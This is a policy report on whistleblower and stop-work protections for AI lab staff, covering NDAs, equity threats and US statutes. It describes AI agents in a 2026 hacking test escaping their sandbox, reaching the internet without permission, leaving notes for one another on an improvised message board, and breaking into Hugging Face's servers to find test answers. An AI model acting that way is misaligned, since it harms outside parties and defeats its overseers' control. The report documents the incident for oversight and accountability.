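# Whistleblower protections and a right to stop work for employees of AI laboratories

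## What laboratory staff can see, and the three things they may want to do about it

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers to punish workers for reporting misconduct or danger. A right to stop work goes further by letting workers halt a dangerous activity without a manager's approval. Employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are often the first to see that something is wrong, but their whistleblower protections are patchy and a right to stop work is mostly just an idea.

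Most people in the field call these companies labs, but their legal name is "frontier developers". Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and must give the state more information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best-known developers of frontier models.

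### What staff know and regulators do not

Outsiders know fairly little about how these companies test and guard their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, draws on an index that scores 14 developers on how much they publish. The developers averaged 47% on the risks of their models, 31% on what they do about those risks, and 15% on what happens once the models are in use. The scores date from 2024, before SB 53 required large developers to publish a safety framework, so the first two may well be higher now. They also measure only what companies publish, so a company with a low score may still be careful.

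Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are. They added that the companies had only weak duties to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

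That information includes test results and security problems. An OpenAI employee told TIME anonymously that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch them, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where a model can act without touching anything outside. Even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, some OpenAI staff were warning the company's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could access its technology relatively easily, according to five people quoted anonymously in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world.

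Staff also see the arguments that precede a release decision, while the public sees only whether the model launches. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns raised by its researchers. The New York Times reported this in an article that DT Next also published, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

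SB 53 gives regulators only limited information about actual incidents. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the statute defines the term narrowly. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers tampering with a model, stealing one or losing control of one, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out.

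In July 2026 OpenAI's systems broke into another company's servers, and California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED's reading relies partly on the law's exception for tests. Whether that exception applies is debatable, because it concerns tests for deception and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Europe's reporting rules may also not cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

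### Reporting, refusing and halting

An employee who thinks the work has become dangerous can always resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did so publicly in 2026, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Other staff stayed and urged their executives to pause, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Resigning can draw a lot of attention, as Coxon's resignation did, but the work usually continues and the employee can no longer see it.

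Employees who stay may want to do one of three things about a danger. The mildest is to report it to a manager, a board, a regulator or a journalist, and leave them to decide what to do. An employee can also refuse to take part. A right to refuse protects someone who will not run a test, but a colleague may still run it. The third is to stop the work, which requires stop-work authority, the power to halt an activity, including other people's part in it.

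A mistaken report wastes the time of whoever checks it, and may leak a secret if it goes to the wrong place. A mistaken refusal loses about a day of one person's work. A mistaken halt can idle a whole team and many expensive computers. Employers and legislators will therefore probably resist halts most strongly, and a rule that protects reports need not protect refusals or halts.

### The contract and the pay

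The terms of the job partly determine what an employee dares to do. Most American employment is at will, which means the employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. A lab can dismiss a researcher because a manager dislikes her memos, without having to show that her work was poor.

A protected disclosure, which is a report that the law shields from punishment, is an exception to that freedom. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, who receives it and what the person making it believed. The same memo about a faulty test might be protected if it goes to a state attorney general but not if it goes to a newspaper. Subject matter is a particular difficulty in AI because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, many existing protections centre on violations of law, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not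 have broken any law. Retaliation is harm an employer does to someone for making a protected disclosure, such as dismissing them, demoting them or cutting their bonus.

Contracts can discourage employees from speaking out. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing the company's confidential information, so an engineer who has signed one cannot freely show a test log to a friend at a university. A non-disparagement term forbids criticism, even when it is based on public facts. A former employee who has agreed to one might get into trouble for posting that the company's published safety report lacks detail.

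Staff may also have money at stake. Labs pay them partly in shares or share-like units, which they earn over time. Vested equity is the portion already earned. On a four-year grant that vests evenly, someone who leaves after two years has earned half. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI and declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

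Equity in a private company is also hard to turn into cash. Staff generally have to wait for the company to arrange a tender offer, in which they can sell some of their holding. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to list their shares on the stock market, which should eventually make staff less dependent on the company for a chance to sell.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, shows what staff can know and how little may result. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Most of them already had the answer they needed, and the break-in did not improve their scores, according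 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates below come from that account, except that of the 27 June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal software service, which becomes an improvised message board |
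| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the software service; OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and restarts the tests; agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
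| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the intrusion public |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, and the company begins to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, notifies Hugging Face and announces its involvement |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported. Inside OpenAI's network, they could read 956 stored secrets.

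On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on "information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own claim, it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised the alarm. In both accounts, about a week had passed by then.

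Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*, the complaint says OpenAI had made 27 of them public. If that is right, the public had heard of only about a third. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information, which would include current employees, to get in touch.

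OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). There is some support for this, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. But the reply does not address the missed signs. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has also said that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board that another team had observed in late May. So one team had the information some six weeks before the attack, but it did not reach the leaders who most needed it.

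Outsiders found some of the evidence, but only months later. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that the agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

Months before the attack, at least two employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to the New York Times article in DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, so the exchange is fairly well established. The claim that no extra security measures followed rests on the two employees' word. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

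### An engineer with a warning

Little is public about those two employees' contracts or positions, so this report uses an invented employee whose circumstances it can describe in full. She is an engineer on OpenAI's infrastructure team in San Francisco. She and her actions are fictional, but the dates of the events around her are real.

On Saturday 4 July, a week before the break-in, the software service goes down. She reads the logs and sees that agents that should have had no internet connection have been reaching the internet. She writes to her manager that the test environment is not isolated, and asks that the tests stay off until somebody has shown that it is. Her manager thanks her. The security team closes the hole it knows about and rebuilds the service, and the tests are running again by Wednesday. She thinks the agents still have other ways to reach the internet.

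She is employed at will, and her NDA covers the logs. Most of her savings are vested units that she hopes to sell in the next tender offer. Nobody has been harmed yet, she cannot name a law that anyone has broken, and nothing she has read mentions Hugging Face. She may also be wrong, since colleagues who know the system better have looked at the repair and are satisfied.

Her manager already knows, but who else may she tell? She could go to the board, the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services, a member of Congress or a reporter, or try to warn the outside companies whose machines the agents might reach. Can OpenAI fire her for telling any of them, or for the email she has already sent? Does it matter whether she turns out to be right? If her manager asks her to restart a test herself, can she refuse and keep her job?

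She can stop the test in the sense that her credentials let her shut the machines down. It is harder to say whether she has the authority to do so, and what would happen to her if she did it without that authority.

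## How OpenAI's exit agreements deterred reporting, and the letters of 2024

In early 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and warned them that refusing could cost them equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed these terms in May 2024. According to Piper, whom Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes, the agreement bound people for life, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. The threat to equity had been in OpenAI's paperwork since 2019. OpenAI withdrew most of the terms within about a week of Piper's report.

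### What a leaver had to sign

OpenAI gave employees share-like "profit participation units", which for many were worth more than their salary. One line in the paperwork for new employees required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units. A general release is normally a promise not to sue the employer, so the line looked routine, and the staff who spoke to Piper had given it little thought.

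Departing employees received a separation letter with the same condition: to keep any vested units, "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 ...". Besides a promise not to sue, the release contained a non-disparagement term with no end date and required the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", according to excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A separate clause covered the employee's liability for breaking the confidentiality and non-disparagement promises, as well as promises about competing with OpenAI and poaching from it.

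In return, leavers kept the units they had already earned. This weakens the agreement, because a contract generally needs each side to give something new. OpenAI could answer that its staff had agreed when they joined to sign a release, so the units had always depended on it, but agreeing to sign an ordinary release does not obviously mean agreeing to lifelong silence. One person who signed later wrote that they had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

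Departing employees had little time to get such advice. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the letter allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, and OpenAI refused. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was just following the rules. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

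One former employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its warning that it might cancel the units and wrote instead that anyone who did not sign would be shut out of future tender offers. Someone who refused might hold units worth millions of dollars for years without being able to sell them. The new threat also let OpenAI say, truthfully, that it had not taken away anyone's equity.

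In April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the founding documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. They allowed the company to choose who could sell in a tender offer, and to reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". So the equity terms also mattered to employees with no plans to leave. An employee fired over an awkward report could in principle lose her vested equity as well as her job.

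### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

Altman may well not have known, since chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause. It is harder to believe that the leadership as a whole did not know, because Kwon had signed a separation letter that set out the threat in plain language. The claim that OpenAI never cancelled any units is plausible but a weak defence, because most leavers gave in, according to Piper, and OpenAI therefore seldom had to decide whether to carry out the threat.

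On 23 May the company wrote to its former employees and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

| Term | Before | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Vested units | Lost unless the leaver signed within 60 days | OpenAI said it had never cancelled any and never would |
| Ban on criticism | For life | Gone from the standard papers; OpenAI released former staff unless the ban was mutual |
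| Secrecy about the agreement | For life | Unclear for some people, because the emails differed |
| Access to tender offers | At OpenAI's discretion | No firm promise; OpenAI did not "expect" to stop letting former staff sell |
| Confidentiality agreement signed on joining | In force | In force |

In a mutual ban, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had one, according to Piper.

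The emails caused some confusion. Some said that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement, while others lifted only the terms on criticism and poaching. One former employee who received the narrower version realised that they could now criticise OpenAI but could not mention that they had ever been forbidden to. They asked OpenAI for permission to mention it and got it. Another pointed out that the agreement could only be changed in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether an email from OpenAI alone had any legal force. Piper, who stayed in touch with many former employees, was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had released nearly all of them.

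Former staff seem to have kept their access to tender offers. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees were due to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, according to Goldman (2024). That fits what OpenAI had said it expected, but it is little evidence of how the company treats its critics, because the sellers' names are not public.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

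Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later, according to TIME. He wrote at the time that the roughly $2 million in equity he was risking by refusing to sign was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing the equity would have left the family with roughly $350,000.

He refused, and was prepared to give up most of what his family owned, because he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future. He was not yet sure what he would say and was rather nervous of media attention. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI and argue from public facts, but he could not publish what he had seen in internal documents.

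Kokotajlo ultimately lost no money by refusing to sign. By late May 2024 he had confirmed that he still had the units, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. Neither he nor the colleagues who signed could have known this when they made their decisions.

### The letters of June, July and August 2024

On 4 June Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

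The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation, with anonymity that staff can verify.
3. To let staff raise such concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
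4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The commitment on confidential information is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, and should not release more than necessary. But they did not define "adequate" or say who decides that a process has failed. A company could reasonably object that each employee would decide for herself whether her disclosure was justified, and that publishing a security weakness helps attackers. But without the commitment, an employee whose board ignores her has nowhere to take evidence that the company calls confidential.

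In its reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline for concerns. It did not take up the four commitments.

The next letter went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements in June. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to press for action, and the letter became public on 13 July. Kohn's firm listed four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

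- The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up compensation that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers.

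The consent requirement is probably the most damaging of these for someone with a warning, because she would have to tell her employer she wanted to report it and then wait for permission. The compensation can also be large, because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, to fine the company for each improper agreement, and to make it tell past and present employees about their right to report. He also anticipated the reply that OpenAI had already corrected its practices. In 2015 the SEC penalised KBR, an engineering company, for a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording.

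OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Removing those terms addresses only part of the complaint, because it leaves the need for consent in place. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but nobody could establish whether it had opened an investigation.

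Congress got involved through Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade. His office gave the letter to the press, and he said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. His staff twice asked OpenAI for records in July. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman directly, with a deadline of 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities in that time, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

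The question about permission is a good one, but the answer would be hard to interpret. If only two people had asked for permission, it might be because few had anything to report or because few dared to ask.

### Why a term that no court would enforce can still deter

The best general evidence on this comes from *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress. GAO staff interviewed officials at four federal agencies and people at six organisations that either help whistleblowers or advise on handling their reports. At least four of the six organisations said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage people from reporting. The interviewees explained that courts would probably not enforce the broadest NDAs, but the people who signed them may not know that.

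Finding out whether an agreement would hold up in court costs money. Two of the organisations mentioned lawyers' fees as a deterrent, and an employer can run up those fees by going to court over an agreement even when it will probably lose. An employee may also fear that no other company in the field will hire her.

Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, told GAO that some people had refused to help an investigation, or had limited their help, because of an NDA. Others cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, as their NDAs required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

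This evidence doesn't show how many reports NDAs have prevented. The six organisations mostly hear from people who at least considered reporting, so they may underestimate how many never got that far. But because they work on this problem for a living, they may also overestimate how common it is. The FTC's evidence is firmer because it concerns particular people who held back, but GAO does not say how many there were.

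Some former OpenAI employees doubt that the exit agreements made much difference. One who had signed wrote that fear of financial penalties never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They had already sold their equity, so they had less to lose than most. The former employee thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to keep researchers quiet, as did the labs' informal power to stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for the critics' friends.

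*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that at least 12 of the former employees it listed as possibly bound had gone to work on AI policy, and six on safety evaluations. If such people say nothing bad about OpenAI, the public may take that as a good sign. Jacob Hilton, who had been under one of the agreements himself and signed the June letter, replied that people in those jobs have other reasons not to attack individual companies, and that he doubted they had felt constrained in their official work. He may be right, but the secrecy clause prevented outsiders from knowing whether someone was silent because of a contract or because they had no complaint.

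The confidentiality agreement is probably the bigger obstacle for someone who wants to report a specific danger, because it covers the evidence. The threat to equity affects whether someone criticizes the company at all.

### The equity at risk and the back pay a court might award

A court can compensate a whistleblower for retaliation, but the award may be small compared with the equity at stake. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, provides one of the more generous remedies. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC can sue for double back pay with interest, reinstatement and legal costs.

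Suppose the engineer had made such a report and OpenAI had fired her under the old terms. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so assume she earns that much equity each year on a four-year grant. She is halfway through the grant, has sold nothing, and the unit price does not change. Assume also that her salary is $300,000, that she spends a year out of work before finding a job at the same salary, and that she wins in court. The salary and the year out of work are invented.

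| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity that OpenAI could cancel | 2 × $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Unvested equity that she loses by being fired | 2 × $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Salary lost in a year | 1 × $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Double back pay, counting salary only | 2 × $300,000 | $600,000 |

The award is a fifth of her vested equity, so she would have to be out of work for five years before double back pay matched the equity. The size of the equity also helps explain why a clause that may be unenforceable can still deter her from reporting. If she thought OpenAI had only a one-in-ten chance of successfully cancelling her units, her expected loss would still be $300,000, or a year's salary.

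The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If the court also counted the equity she would have earned during her year out of work, her back pay would be $1.8 million and the doubled award $3.6 million, which is more than the vested equity. A few very large packages may also pull up the average. For someone who earned $300,000 a year in equity, two years' vested units would be worth $600,000, the same as the award without lost equity.

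OpenAI has since promised not to cancel vested units, so the remaining risk is being unable to sell them. Roytburg's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 and had about $700,000 in shares. He could not sell them until after the company's stock market listing and the lockup that followed, during which insiders may not sell. He thought the price might plausibly halve. If OpenAI kept the engineer out of a tender offer and the price then halved, she would lose $1.5 million even though the company had not cancelled any of her units.

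Ho said publicly that the labs were overvalued while those shares made up a huge proportion of his net worth, so unsold equity evidently does not deter everyone from speaking publicly. But he was criticising the company's value as an investment, and someone with a safety complaint might expect a less friendly reaction.

### What other laboratories ask for

Less is public about the terms at other companies. In mid-2024 a LessWrong user alleged that Anthropic had bound at least one employee with a hidden non-disparagement agreement. A current employee replied that he had reread his contract and was fairly sure it contained no such agreement. This was weak reassurance, because OpenAI's staff had not seen their exit agreement until they left. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then confirmed that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in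 some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Most of what has come out since then concerns vesting. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in 2026 after four months at the company, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still held equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, which he also criticised.

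OpenAI, too, used to make new employees wait before any of their equity vested. It cut the wait from 12 months, the industry standard, to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and Elon Musk's xAI also shortened its own, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. The change should also make it a little easier to raise a concern early on, because an employee fired in her fifth month now keeps the equity for the months she has worked instead of losing all of it.

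### Reading an agreement now

An employee who wants to know whether her equity is at risk should read more than her NDA. At OpenAI, the threats to equity were spread across the joining paperwork, the separation letter and the founding documents of the company that held the units. In documents like these, she should check whether she must meet any conditions after leaving to keep her vested equity, what happens to it if the company dismisses her, and who decides whether she can sell in a tender offer. She should be wary of any term that leaves a decision to the company's "sole discretion". If she does not have the equity documents, she should ask for them well before she needs them, because she may have only a week to respond to the exit papers.

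She should then check whether the NDA exempts reports to government, and how broadly. A good exemption lets her contact any agency without asking the company first or telling it afterwards. If the exemption is missing or too narrow, three sets of rules may still help her.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement for that purpose. According to GAO, the SEC brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reporting between 2011 and November 2024, 11 of them in the 2024 financial year. The largest penalty was $18 million, which J.P. Morgan paid in 2024. That is about 0.01% of the $157 billion that OpenAI was worth at the end of that year.

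The rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. It does not cover a dangerous test unless the company has also, for instance, misled investors about its safety. The SEC can fine a company and ask a court to change its future behaviour, but it cannot give anyone their job back. The other agencies that GAO examined offer less help with NDAs. The FTC has declared that contracts that impede its investigations are unenforceable, but it does not act against the contracts themselves and cannot protect people who report to it from retaliation. Bills in Congress would stop AI companies from making staff waive their right to report.

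A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives immunity under trade-secret law to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) mentions the statute in connection with the complaint. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, so leaving it out is a sign of careless or hostile drafting.

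The immunity does not cover disclosures to a journalist, a friend at another lab or the public. It does not stop the company from firing the employee, and because it concerns trade-secret law, the company might still try to sue her for breach of contract. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so it may not help with a danger that breaks no law.

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, says that a non-disparagement term in a separation agreement may not stop a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. According to GAO, this covers harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. The agreement must state this exception, so if a California lab's exit agreement omits it, the departing employee has good grounds to question the agreement before signing. The act still lets the company forbid criticism of conduct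 that is reckless but lawful.

None of the three clearly protects the engineer if she sends the logs to an agency on Sunday 5 July, because she cannot identify a law that was broken. She would do better to start with a lawyer, who can look for a possible violation she has missed. If she suspects a violation, the trade-secret immunity lets her show the lawyer the logs in confidence.

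## Which general US laws already protect a report

No single US law protects the employees of private companies when they report a danger. Congress has passed about 60 narrower whistleblower laws, on subjects such as meat safety, tax evasion and airline safety, Stephen Kohn said in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. States have passed their own, and most of these federal and state laws were written before frontier models existed.

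Whether a law protects a report usually depends on four things: what the report is about, whether the law covers the employer, who received the report, and whether the employee brings a claim in time. A report that fails on any of these gets no protection from that law, but another law may still protect it. The engineer's email of 4 July is unlikely to qualify under the securities laws but has a better chance under California's.

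### Securities law before and after a listing

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on shareholder fraud. A report of a dangerous test is not covered unless, as with the SEC's rule on NDAs, the company has also misled somebody, for instance by telling investors that its tests run in isolation when its staff know they do not.

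Courts look for a close connection between the danger and shareholder fraud. Christian Nielsen, who managed fire-safety work at the engineering company AECOM, complained that a colleague was letting designs pass as approved without a proper review. AECOM fired him, and in 2014 a federal appeals court rejected his claim because he could not reasonably have believed that the lapse amounted to shareholder fraud. An AI researcher would have a better case if her company had made investors a specific promise about the safeguard that failed.

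The act covers companies whose shares are registered with the SEC, and subsidiaries that appear in their consolidated accounts. It already protects US staff at Meta and, through its parent company Alphabet, at Google DeepMind. Courts have mostly refused to apply the act to people who work abroad, so it probably doesn't protect DeepMind's staff in London. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gain protection when the registration that goes with a stock market listing takes effect. Filing the documents is not enough, so an employee fired a week before the registration takes effect would probably have no claim.

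In 2014 the Supreme Court extended the act to employees of a public company's private contractors. Lower courts have mostly limited that ruling to misconduct connected with the contractor's work for the public company. The act therefore probably does not cover a lab's whole staff just because the lab sells software to Microsoft.

The act protects reports made to a supervisor, to a colleague with the power to investigate, to a federal agency or to Congress, but not to the press. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that it did not protect two Boeing auditors who lost their jobs after speaking to a Seattle newspaper about the company's financial controls.

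The Dodd-Frank Act covers private companies as well as listed ones and offers double back pay, which makes it the more attractive law. But it protects only people who have reported a possible securities violation to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected violations to senior managers and lost his job before telling the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he was not a whistleblower under the act.

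For staff at an unlisted lab, protection therefore depends on the order of events. If the engineer believes that OpenAI has misled its investors and tells only her manager, neither securities law protects her. Dodd-Frank protects her if she files with the SEC first. After a listing, her email to her manager could qualify under Sarbanes-Oxley without any filing, which is probably the biggest change a listing would make to her position. The email would still have to report a fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

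### Companies with federal contracts

The False Claims Act protects employees who try to stop their employer from fraudulently claiming government money, including those who do so by complaining internally. The Act might apply if a lab knowingly gave the Pentagon a false certification that it met a security requirement, but it would not apply if the lab honestly told the Pentagon about a weak test environment.

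Two other statutes are more useful to someone with a safety concern, because they protect some reports of danger as well as reports of illegality. 10 USC 4701 covers contractors of the Department of Defense and NASA, 41 USC 4712 covers contractors of most civilian agencies, and both cover subcontractors and grantees. They protect an employee who reasonably believes she has evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). They also protect reports of serious mismanagement, waste or abuse of authority, and of breaches of law connected with federal contracts and grants. The employee may report to Congress, an inspector general, a law enforcement agency, or someone at the company whose job includes dealing with misconduct, and no agreement can waive these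 rights.

Most of the largest labs have done business with the Pentagon. The Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025, and agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, in May 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The May agreements did not include Anthropic, so its staff might have to rely on another federal contract or grant for protection.

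OpenAI could still dispute that the engineer works for a contractor, because its 2025 award went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, and was a prototype agreement rather than an ordinary procurement contract. It could also argue that the danger must relate to the government's work, but the wording of the two contractor statutes favours the engineer. When Congress protected people who worked on the 2009 economic stimulus, it limited danger reports to those "related to the implementation or use of covered funds", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026). The contractor statutes contain no such limit.

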